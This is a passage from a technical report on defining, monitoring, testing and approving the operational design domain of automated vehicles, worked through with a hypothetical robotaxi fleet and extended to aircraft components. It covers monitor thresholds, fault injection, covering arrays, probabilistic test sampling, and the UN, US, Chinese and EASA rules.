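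The OOD monitor missed no errors at any level of noise, but only because it rejected nearly every image. At the mildest level it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. Under medium "frosted" blur, by contrast, the network's error rate nearly doubled, to 38.6%, but the monitor still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as before the blur, presumably because the blur hardly altered the four properties the monitor measured. The OMS monitor did worst under heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors.

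These monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft receives a continuous sequence. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good inputs for safety-critical use. Evidence from real operation is also scarce. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool for learned systems of all kinds. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use.

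### Thresholds and delay

Suppose the taxi has a monitor that wrongly rejects 8% of good images, like the best monitor in the landing experiment. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm almost every second. The company could require five rejections in a row before the taxi responds, which would delay the response by half a second, or 11 metres at 80 km/h. If errors in successive images were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every eight hours. But successive images are nearly identical, so wrong rejections usually come in runs. The company therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on real drives rather than calculate it from the error rate on single images.

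The margin that keeps a taxi from stopping and restarting in changeable rain also helps with values the taxi estimates as it drives. A taxi that slows down when its estimated detection distance falls below 55 metres could speed up again only after the estimate has stayed above 65 metres for two minutes. Otherwise, small errors in the estimate would make it brake repeatedly in front of other cars.

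### Enough warning before a rain front

A monitor that responds only when the taxi crosses a limit responds too late, because the taxi then has to carry out its fallback in conditions it wasn't designed for. Ferreira and Fallahi point to research in which monitoring detects an approaching limit and restricts what the vehicle does before driving becomes unsafe. The longer the fallback takes, the earlier the warning must come.

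Suppose a band of heavy rain is moving towards the suburb at 25 km/h. The taxis leave their ODD when the one-minute average rainfall rate at any gauge in the district passes 7.6 mm/h. One taxi on the main road has just passed a lay-by, and the next is 3 km away. The road is still wet from an earlier shower, so the taxi is doing 65 km/h and will take 166 seconds to reach it. With 10 seconds allowed for a message from the operations centre and 20 for pulling in and stopping, the taxi needs 196 seconds in total.

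The gauges can't give that much notice. If the rain at the first gauge increases by 4 mm/h every minute, the average passes the limit 144 seconds after the first drops. Even if the operations centre reacted to the first drop, the taxi would need another 52 seconds after the limit was passed to stop safely. The average also lags behind a rising value, so when it reads 7.6 mm/h, rain is already falling at 9.6 mm/h.

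The company therefore needs to know about the rain before it arrives. Suppose it buys weather radar images, which come every five minutes.

| Stage | Longest time |
| --- | --- |
| Wait for the next radar image | 300 s |
| Message from the operations centre | 10 s |
| Drive 3 km to the lay-by at 65 km/h | 166 s |
| Pull in and stop | 20 s |
| Total | 496 s |

At 25 km/h, the rain covers 3.4 km in 496 seconds, so the centre must call the taxis in as soon as an image shows heavy rain within 3.4 km of the nearest gauge. If the wind could push the rain at 40 km/h, the distance rises to 5.5 km.

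Choosing 5.5 km means that when the rain moves at its usual 25 km/h, some taxis will be parked for about ten minutes before it arrives. Sometimes the rain will fade or miss the suburb altogether. More frequent images would help more than a better taxi, because waiting for an image takes up most of the total time. With an image every minute, 2.8 km would be enough, even for rain moving at 40 km/h.

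Earlier warning also allows a gentler response. Heavy rain 10 km away will take at least 15 minutes to reach the first gauge, even at 40 km/h. If the dispatcher then stops accepting trips of more than ten minutes, most taxis can finish their trips and return to the depot. This matters because the lay-bys can't hold all forty taxis.

### Narrowing the domain during a trip

The taxi can sometimes stay inside a smaller ODD instead of leaving the ODD altogether. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that an automated vehicle keep a representation of its ODD in software and modify it to match what the vehicle can currently do. Colwell built a proof of concept for a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

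The company's minimum equipment lists already restrict the taxi after a fault, but they treat each component as either working or failed. Mut, of the Institute for AI Safety and Security, illustrates partial loss with a system that can brake with up to 3 kN and an ODD that covers braking with up to 2 kN. A vehicle that can still brake with 2.4 kN after a partial failure could keep its whole ODD, but at 1.5 kN it would have to give up the situations that call for harder braking.

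The most useful quantities for the taxi to track are its braking deceleration and its detection distance, which together determine its safe speed. It could estimate its detection distance by recording how far away it first detects signposts that are on its map. Suppose it usually detects them at 120 metres, but at only 80 on a rainy day. If its detection distance for a lorry tyre in the lane also shrinks by a third, from 55 to 37 metres, its highest safe speed in rain falls from 65 to about 52 km/h. The company would have to test whether the two distances do shrink by the same proportion, because signposts, unlike tyres, are reflective.

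Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, describe a system's ODD as the union of the parts that its different configurations cover. In their example, a network of battery-powered sensors, the batteries last five to eight years at minimum transmission power. Maximum power copes with strong interference but drains the batteries in one to three years. Software can switch between these settings as conditions change.

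They also sketch a system that would detect conditions outside its ODD, go to a safe state, and then extend the ODD by finding and installing new components. They call parts of this design speculative. For a taxi, extending the ODD would be much harder to justify than restricting it, because an extended domain includes conditions that nobody has approved, while a restricted one contains only conditions that the company has already examined, provided it examined them with the same fault present.

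### Cutting the domain into micro-ODDs

Koopman and colleagues take the idea of smaller domains further by dividing the whole ODD into "micro-ODDs", regions small enough for engineers to prove something about each one. They start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, which includes a formula for the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

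Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to react and may accelerate at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula misses collisions that happen partway through braking when the car behind has better brakes, and added a correction.

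They calculated the distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second. In these rows the car in front can brake at up to 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Braking available to the car behind | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 41 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g, as on ice | 695 m |

A car with a single ODD that included ice would have to stay 695 metres behind the next car even on a warm summer day. If the ODD is divided into separate regions, the car needs 41 metres on a good dry road and can use the longer distances only in bad conditions.

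The proof for each region holds only while the car is in that region. If the car applies the dry-road distance on ice, it leaves 41 metres where it needs 695. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the method moves uncertainty into the choice of region rather than removing it. The advantage is that this choice can use context. In near-freezing weather, the car can switch to an ice region before it reaches a bridge, without having detected any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, it can switch to a region that assumes a child will follow. Koopman and colleagues also define defensive regions outside the ODD, where the car does its best to stay safe, usually by stopping. They leave the mathematics of choosing between regions to future work.

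They recommend a separate region only where it allows a noticeably shorter distance in common conditions and where the vehicle can observe the difference. By the second test, a separate region for wet roads is reasonable, but one for roads with a thin film of oil is reasonable only if the taxi can detect the oil.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) applies the same approach to a shunting locomotive in the Munich North rail yard.

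The paper argues that a broad ODD for the whole railway would need an uncountable number of tests. It proposes instead a mosaic of small ODDs that engineers can verify from the bottom up. The mosaic begins with two arrival tracks of similar complexity and the switches leading to them. The yard has no control system, so vehicles there move on sight.

A vehicle can be safe within each of two neighbouring regions of a mosaic but unsafe while crossing from one to the other. A car that is 41 metres behind another on a dry road is much too close as soon as it enters the region that requires a gap of 338 metres. Opening the gap by driving 10 km/h slower than the car in front takes about 107 seconds, so the car has to recognise the next region almost two minutes before reaching it.

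### When a monitor shares the detector's weaknesses

Many of these monitors use machine learning themselves, which raises two problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a safety system that shares the driving software's model of the surroundings can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that model. A separate learned monitor leads to a regress, and Christensen and colleagues left neural OOD detectors out of their comparison because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and even its own ODD.

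The objection barely applies to a check that compares a satellite position with a map, because the check has no learned components. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors built on rules like this. The objection applies much more strongly to the OMS monitor in the landing experiment, which relied on the network's internal values and caught very few errors when heavy noise disrupted the network.

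A monitor that depends on a faulty detector can still be useful if the detector's mistakes are visible in its output. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never determined her path. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the label had changed twice. A monitor that checked for unstable labels could have slowed the car at that point, although it would probably also have slowed it for some harmless objects.

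A common reply to the objection is diversity, which means giving the monitor different sensors, software or training data. If the driving software and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If the monitor fails in one in ten of the cases where the driving software fails, both fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Diversity usually helps, but nobody can show by testing that it reduces joint failures to one in 100 million.

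Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant efficiently, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third, with much stronger assurance, shuts it down. In the taxi, a learned monitor with its own sensors could be the second layer, and conventionally engineered emergency braking could be the third. The safety case would then depend on the braking, and the learned monitor would only have to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

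The weak point is that simple braking prevents only some collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current automatic emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. They propose a set of simple backups, each specialised for one micro-ODD, and an assured detector that selects the right one. They think the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need machine learning. This is plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, which a map can do, but less plausible for recognising a lane that a road crew has recently closed with cones. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise such closures even with their full sensors and software.

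## Testing the declared domain and getting it approved

Once the taxi company has declared its domain and designed monitors for the limits, it has to show that the taxis behave as declared, first to its own engineers and then to an authority that can keep the taxis off the road. Nobody can test every permitted situation, so the company also has to justify its choice of tests.

### A merge, and the same merge with a fault

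Thorn and colleagues wrote sample procedures for their four-part test matrix. The procedures cover staff, facilities, the data to record and the criteria for success. One procedure tests a lane change or low-speed merge, and one version of this test uses a straight road at 15 mph (24 km/h). The procedure specifies the environment, the events and the failure behaviour, then gives the test protocol.

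The suburban company could write its own version for the street outside the railway station, where two lanes narrow to one.

| Part | Baseline test | With a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating environment | Straight street, dry, daylight, taxi's lane ends in 60 m | The same |
| Event | A car in the other lane keeps level with the taxi's rear bumper | The same |
| System behaviour | Merge at 24 km/h | The same |
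| Fault | None | The radar covering the other lane stops sending data |
| Success | Taxi merges without making the car brake, or stops before its lane ends | Taxi stays in its lane, stops before it ends and alerts the operations centre |

The criteria need numbers. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the taxi needs 14 metres to stop from 24 km/h. A tester can therefore fail a taxi that is neither merging nor braking 15 metres before the lane ends, even if it manages to merge later.

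The single entry for the radar also covers several tests. The radar may fail before the taxi signals, while it is signalling, or when two of its wheels are over the line. At each of these moments it may either go dead or freeze and keep reporting the empty lane it last measured, which makes six tests. If the radar freezes while a car approaching at 50 km/h gains 14 metres on the taxi in two seconds, the data will not show the car. If the radar fails when the wheels are already over the line, it is too late to stay in the lane, so the company must decide in advance whether the taxi completes the merge with its remaining sensors or stops astride the line.

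### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. A technician can unplug a cable or smear mud on a lens. This closely reproduces the real fault, but it is slow and hard to repeat exactly. Software can drop, delay, freeze or alter the messages between components at the same instant in every run. Testers can also connect the taxi's real computer to simulated sensors and cut off the radar at 80 km/h in heavy traffic without putting anyone at risk.

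The tester has to confirm from the logs that the fault took effect. If the software had already stopped using the radar because of rain, disconnecting it changes nothing, and a pass doesn't show that the system can handle losing the radar. Fault injection also doesn't measure how often a fault occurs, or test faults that nobody has listed.

Testers check a limitation by creating the conditions that expose it, because there is no part to break. To test the cameras' limit in poor light, for example, they have to put a dummy in a dark coat on a street lit at 5 lux.

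### Simulation, test tracks and public roads

Thorn and colleagues' test architecture combines simulation, closed tracks and open roads.

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of variations of a test or to put a virtual child in front of a taxi at 80 km/h. Its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors, tyres and people. Suppose the simulated taxi stops from 50 km/h on a wet road in 25 metres, but the real one needs 31. The simulation would show the taxi stopping in time for a pedestrian 28 metres ahead, when the real taxi would hit them. The company should therefore repeat some simulated tests on a track and compare the results, especially near the limits.

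Track tests use real tyres and sensors, and testers can repeat an event with dummies. But each test takes time, and a track contains only the hazards that somebody has put there.

Testing on public roads exposes the system to hazards that nobody thought of and to local customs, such as the headlight flashing at the narrow bridge, but rare hazards turn up very slowly. If a fleet drives n kilometres without a given kind of crash, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n per kilometre, provided neither the software nor the conditions change. To show a rate below one in 10 million kilometres, the fleet must drive about 30 million kilometres without such a crash. Forty taxis that each drive 200 km a day would take just over ten years, and the company will update its software many times before then.

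*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) places test case allocation within a four-stage process that begins by identifying scenarios. It favours keeping scenarios separate from the test code, because the code is hard to maintain when requirements change. This would make it easier for the taxi company to run the same merge in a simulator and then on a track. A presentation from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces the four-part matrix but adds that identifying testable cases needs more research.

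### Covering pairs and triples

Suppose the company's lists contain 12 environments, the 19 event behaviours from the federal framework, 10 manoeuvres and 8 fault states, one of which is "no fault". They give

12 × 19 × 10 × 8 = 18,240 combinations

A covering array is a much shorter list of tests. In an array of strength 2, every pair of entries from different lists occurs together in at least one test. Strength 3 guarantees the same for every triple. The times below assume that each test on a track takes half an hour.

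| Guarantee | Fewest tests | Track time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 19 × 12 = 228 | 114 hours |
| Every triple | 19 × 12 × 10 = 2,280 | 1,140 hours |
| Every combination | 18,240 | 9,120 hours |

Each test contains one environment and one event, so covering all 228 environment-event pairs takes at least 228 tests. The engineer can cover all the other pairs in the same tests by varying the manoeuvres and faults.

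The minimum for triples can also be achieved with a simple rule. The tester numbers the entries in each list from 0 and runs every combination of environment, event and manoeuvre once. The fault for each test is the one whose number is the remainder when the sum of the three entry numbers is divided by 8. For any environment and event, the ten manoeuvres then cover all eight faults, and the other triples that include a fault are covered in the same way.

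Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that a failure needs only a few conditions at once. Suppose the taxi can pull into a lay-by in rain, pull in without its main lidar, and drive in rain without its main lidar, but fails when all three conditions combine. A set of tests that covers every pair could miss this. There are 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 triples of environment, manoeuvre and fault, and 228 tests can cover at most 228 of them, so over three quarters go untested. If the failure also needs a cyclist beside the kerb, the set includes only one in 80 of the possible four-part combinations. A set that covers every triple would include one in eight.

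The guarantee also depends on how the company draws up its lists. The 12 environments might combine two types of road, three levels of rain and two levels of light. If the engineer enters them as one list, at least one test will combine rain, darkness and the main road. If the engineer enters road, rain and light as separate lists, the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair falls to 19 × 10 = 190, but those tests may omit that dangerous combination.

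Exclusions can also cut a test short. If the taxi is not allowed to join the main road with a fault, a test that combines the fault with joining the road will end when the taxi refuses to pull out. This is a useful check of the refusal, but the taxi never meets the event planned for later in the test. The engineer needs to cover the pairs this test missed in other tests.

A simulator that takes a minute per test could run all 18,240 combinations in 304 hours, so covering arrays are most useful for track tests. But "moderate rain" covers a range of values, as do the gap in traffic and the timing of a fault. Trying five values each for rain, speed, gap and fault timing multiplies the total by 625, to 11.4 million tests, which would take a thousand computers about eight days. The company can limit these extra tests to combinations where it has a physical reason to expect trouble, such as those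 that both lengthen braking distance and shorten detection range.

### Drawing tests from a probability model

A covering array is good for finding failures but gives little indication of how often the taxi will fail in service, because it includes rare and common conditions about equally often. Wiesbrock therefore proposes describing the domain as a probability distribution and drawing tests from it (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026).

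A system's measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. For example, a system that tells dogs from cats recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

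Wiesbrock describes a more realistic domain, automatic trains. An engineer first lists the domain's features, such as track, signals and weather, and divides each into classes, such as gentle and tight curves. Choosing one class for each feature gives an abstract test case. Assigning a probability to every combination by hand would be impractical, so the engineer gives only the overall frequency of each class and a simple function for how two features depend on each other. An algorithm computes the remaining probabilities.

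The dependence between conditions has to be explicit because it can't be worked out from how often each condition occurs. If it rains for 5% of the taxis' driving time and is dark for 30%, rain and darkness may coincide anywhere from 0 to 5% of the time. Treating them as independent gives 1.5%.

The method also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate, and suppose the true rate p is about half of that. The required number of tests is

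n ≥ (z₁₋α√(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

where α and β are the accepted chances of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one, and each z is the matching value from the normal distribution, 1.645 for a chance of 5%. With both chances at 5% and p₀ at one in 1,000, the company needs about 31,500 tests. At one in a million it needs about 31.5 million. Labelled recordings in such numbers are expensive, so Wiesbrock recommends generating simulations.

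As evidence, Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. These results support using the method to estimate an average, but they don't show that anyone can model a whole suburb accurately enough to certify a taxi.

Rare events are the main difficulty. Suppose the forty taxis make 292,000 trips a year and meet a police road check on 20 of them, or one trip in 14,600. A sample of 31,500 trips would then contain about two checks. If the taxis drive through one check in ten, the fleet ignores police officers about twice a year. This adds less than 1% of the permitted failure rate, so the taxis can still pass.

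Wiesbrock partly answers this with an example about fairness. A train fails to detect light-skinned people on the track once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people 200 times as often, yet its average roughly meets a target of one in 100 million. The remedy is to set the target for each group separately and draw the other conditions from their distribution given that group. The taxi company can treat police checks the same way, running several hundred tests of them with a separate pass mark.

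This only helps with events in the model. Anything the author left out has a probability of zero, so sampling will never produce it. The statistics also depend on the taxi being about equally likely to fail in any two situations in the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that achieving this systematically is hardly possible, and advises making the classes as fine as practical.

Wiesbrock's criticism of combinatorial testing is right about estimating failure rates, but a company also tests to find defects it can remove. One reason to keep the covering array is Koopman and Fratrik's rule that no combination can be dismissed merely because it is unlikely. The company can use the array to look for failures, fix the defects, and then draw a fresh sample from the probability model to estimate how often the corrected taxi fails.

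### Two sets of UN rules and their legal status

Governments approved two closely matched UN texts on automated driving in June 2026. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement. Members including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK established it by consensus vote on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each member country now decides how to bring it into national law.

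UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notice, dated 30 July, the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of the notice. It will take effect on the day it is adopted, which will be at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

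### What the company has to show

The UN rules contain few numerical thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the March 2026 session that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No track test could establish that a system meets this requirement, so the manufacturer has to argue that it does.

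Under the draft, manufacturers describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, light, traffic and other road users. This is the narrow meaning of "ODD", close to the operating environment. The requirements on behaviour and the safety case cover the other three parts of the taxi's declaration.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) divides performance into normal, critical and failure situations. For the taxi, joining the main road in a gap is normal, a child running out is critical, and a radar that stops working is a failure. The company could submit the three versions as one family of tests, as with the merge outside the station.

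**The level of safety.** The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to apply that standard if they explain their choice, which can decide the result. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars near the school. The taxi reacts in half a second and stops from 30 km/h in 9.1 metres. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 17.5 metres from the same speed, so the taxi looks much safer. But a careful driver would have slowed to 15 km/h beside the parked cars and would stop in 7.5 metres.

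UN documents call the stable state at the end of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", while SAE International calls it a "minimal risk condition". The newer UN term is more accurate, because a taxi stopped in a live lane has not minimised the risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper of September 2026 lists collisions, faults, ODD exits and a user's failure to take over among the reasons for such a stop, and raises open questions about how to define it and what the manufacturer must do afterwards.

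In its safety case, the company has to argue, with evidence, that its taxis pose no unreasonable risk. For ODD exits, it can start from the three claims that Loba and colleagues make for their automated lorry, which are that it measures correctly, recognises the exit and triggers a stop. The company also needs a fourth claim, that there is somewhere to stop, because its lay-bys can't hold all forty taxis. An assessor who checked only the evidence for the first three claims would not notice that the fourth was missing.

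Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. Under that reading, a taxi that stopped in front of a fire station would count as a successful fallback. The company should record where its taxis stop and whom they obstruct, whether or not it has to report this.

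Monitoring can also use near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A measure this accurate can reveal a trend across a fleet, but would raise many false alarms about individual trips.

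### Gaps that regulators are still closing

The working groups have already found problems in the rules. Another UK paper lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, so a manufacturer could claim to meet them without anyone checking. It also lists assessments that have no matching requirement. A further UK paper on remote support suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected help doesn't arrive, which was the central problem in the San Francisco power cut.

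Japan has asked how to regulate end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Fault injection is harder in these systems. In a conventional system, a tester can delete a pedestrian from the data passed to the planning software and see whether another layer catches the mistake. An end-to-end system may have no such data to alter, so the tester can only change the sensor input and observe what the car does.

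The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, partly to avoid re-approving a model after every update. This would make frequent improvements easier, but the rules would need to ensure that someone repeats the tests whose results an update could change. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a software release that changed predictions about other road users.

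British officials have also considered approving a driving system separately from its vehicle, but they warn that the requirements may be hard to split between the two. For example, the taxi's top speed in rain depends on both its detection distance, which comes largely from the driving system, and its braking distance, which comes largely from the car.

### UL 4600 and practice in the United States

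UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Like the UN rules, it centres on a safety case. It gives developers and assessors long lists of topics that the case should address, but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. Developers in any country can follow it, but meeting it doesn't give a vehicle legal approval.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. In the EU, an authority tests and approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. A safety case fits more easily into the European system because an official has the job of judging the argument. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't incorporate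 a global regulation notifies the UN forum and gives the reason.

NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run until at least 31 July 2027. Possible chapters in the guidance cover safety cases, work zones, remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. Several of these topics match the failures at Cruise and Waymo. For now, American operators face pressure mainly after something has gone wrong, through recalls and state permits, as when California ordered Waymo to stay off its freeways.

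China has a binding national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How an assessor recognises a weak declaration

An authority may run its own confirmatory tests. These can expose a careless declaration, provided the company doesn't know in advance which combinations the assessor will choose, but they can't establish that a taxi is safe. If the taxi fails in 5% of the combinations it is supposed to handle, 20 tests chosen at random have a 64% chance of including at least one failure. The chance drops to 18% if it fails in 1%. An assessor is therefore more likely to find failures by reading the declaration first and aiming the tests at its weak points.

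| Warning sign | What the assessor can do |
| --- | --- |
| A limit has no unit or measuring period | Ask two of the company's engineers separately whether a given shower is inside it |
| A limit has no monitor | Ask which signal changes at the limit, then follow it to the brakes |
| The tests cluster in mild conditions | Plot them by rain and speed, and test the empty corner |
| Every fault is a complete loss before the trip starts | Freeze or delay a sensor in the middle of a merge |
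| No combination is excluded | Ask for the top speed in rain with the main lidar lost |
| The fallback tests involve one taxi | Simulate forty taxis leaving the ODD at once |
| The evidence comes from older software | Ask what has changed and which tests the company repeated |
| Nobody recorded a failed test | Ask for the raw logs and the tests that the company discarded |

The document's revision history often reveals more than its latest version. Suppose the taxi fails to respond to a steward's signals on carnival day, and a week later "stewards' signals" appears among the exclusions. The change is reasonable if the company also closed the carnival route or modified the taxi to recognise a steward and stop. If the company only added the exclusion, the taxi will fail in the same way at the next carnival.

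## Applying the method to aircraft, ships and general-purpose AI

Other fields have borrowed the term "ODD" from road vehicles but have not always adopted all four parts. Aviation regulators attach one set of conditions to a whole function and a more detailed set to its machine-learning component. The new international code for autonomous ships covers faults and fallback in detail but covers events only briefly. A 2023 proposal for general-purpose AI extends only the operating environment.

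### Two domains for one aircraft function

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define operating conditions twice, once for the complete AI-based system, such as an automatic landing function, and once for the "constituent", the component that contains the learned model. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls the first set of conditions the "operational domain" and the second the "ODD".

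EASA gives two reasons for this. Aircraft engineers record the conditions in which a product must work, but not as formally as machine learning requires. The conditions for the whole system are also too coarse for choosing training data. A landing function might need daylight and clear weather, but a network that finds the runway in camera images, like the one in the landing experiment described earlier, also needs limits on brightness, contrast and blur. Engineers use the component's ODD to select and prepare the training images, and later to monitor the images that arrive in flight.

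*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how to derive the smaller domain from the larger one. Its example is the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly, with speed given as a Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound). For a learned component that works only during take-off, engineers take the bottom of the envelope and narrow it again for the model inside the component.

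| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Learned model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |

The model's domain excludes take-offs from below sea level because the engineers have too little data on them. The component's domain expands in service because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the engineers did not intend the component for cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement.

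The component contains the model and software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. At Amsterdam's airport, which lies about 11 feet below sea level, an aircraft on the runway is inside the component's domain but outside the model's. Kaakai and colleagues require that the model never receive data from this gap between the domains. If the component used a conventional method below sea level and the model above it, it would switch between them just after lift-off, which is a bad time to change modes. Using the conventional method for the whole take-off would be safer.

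### Data inside and outside the boundary

Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data a component can receive into categories, which apply to the learned model's domain. The examples come from their take-off envelope.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
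| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and this can happen | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, but this can't happen | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, since no runway is that high |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | The same reading, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
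| Novelty | Inside the domain only because the specification lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Their formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. Their examples only make sense with two or more parameters at their limits, so the table requires two or more.

Whether an operating point is a corner case or an outlier depends on the domain. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is a corner case for the component but an outlier for the model, so engineers who share a test report have to say which domain's boundary they mean.

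The categories are useful because they need different remedies. For edge and corner cases, software can monitor for extreme values and hand over to another system. An inlier looks like good data, so checking it against an independent source is the best defence. If a second altimeter reads 20,000 ft but the model's input is 2,000 ft, the component should not act on the model's output. When outliers appear in service, engineers need to ask whether the domain should have included them, as with the cargo aircraft.

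Novelty is the hardest category to handle, because a monitor that checks only altitude and speed can't detect it. If engineers had known to measure the missing parameter, they would have put it in the specification. The suburban taxi has the same problem when its taxonomy has no entry for the age of a map. Kaakai and colleagues rely mainly on searching more thoroughly for parameters during development. Checking the model's output can also help, but only if the wrong response falls outside the permitted range.

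The example of novelty exaggerates the effect of temperature. In it, warm air makes the component respond at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed does give a lower Mach number, but air 30 °C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28. Lowering it to 0.225 would take air at about 190 °C. Temperature can still cause this kind of error, so it belongs in the specification.

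### What the aviation account leaves out

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of a domain into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind, ice and dust. Operational parameters include altitude, Mach number and the angles at which the aircraft flies. System health parameters specify whether the system must work only when nothing has failed, or also with a failed sensor, a failed actuator or a damaged control surface.

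The health group includes faults in the domain, which most road standards don't do. The operational group covers the aircraft's state, much as the table for the taxi's operating environment includes its speed, but it doesn't cover manoeuvres. There is no group for objects and events. Kaakai and colleagues contrast their approach with the scenarios that car developers use, which is where events usually appear. A point such as "Mach 0.2 at 500 ft" doesn't show whether another aircraft is crossing the runway. It also doesn't include what happened earlier, whereas the right response to a stopped school bus depends on what the bus did a few seconds before. This may not matter for a component that calculates a control setting from its current inputs, but engineers also need a list of events for one that has to avoid traffic.

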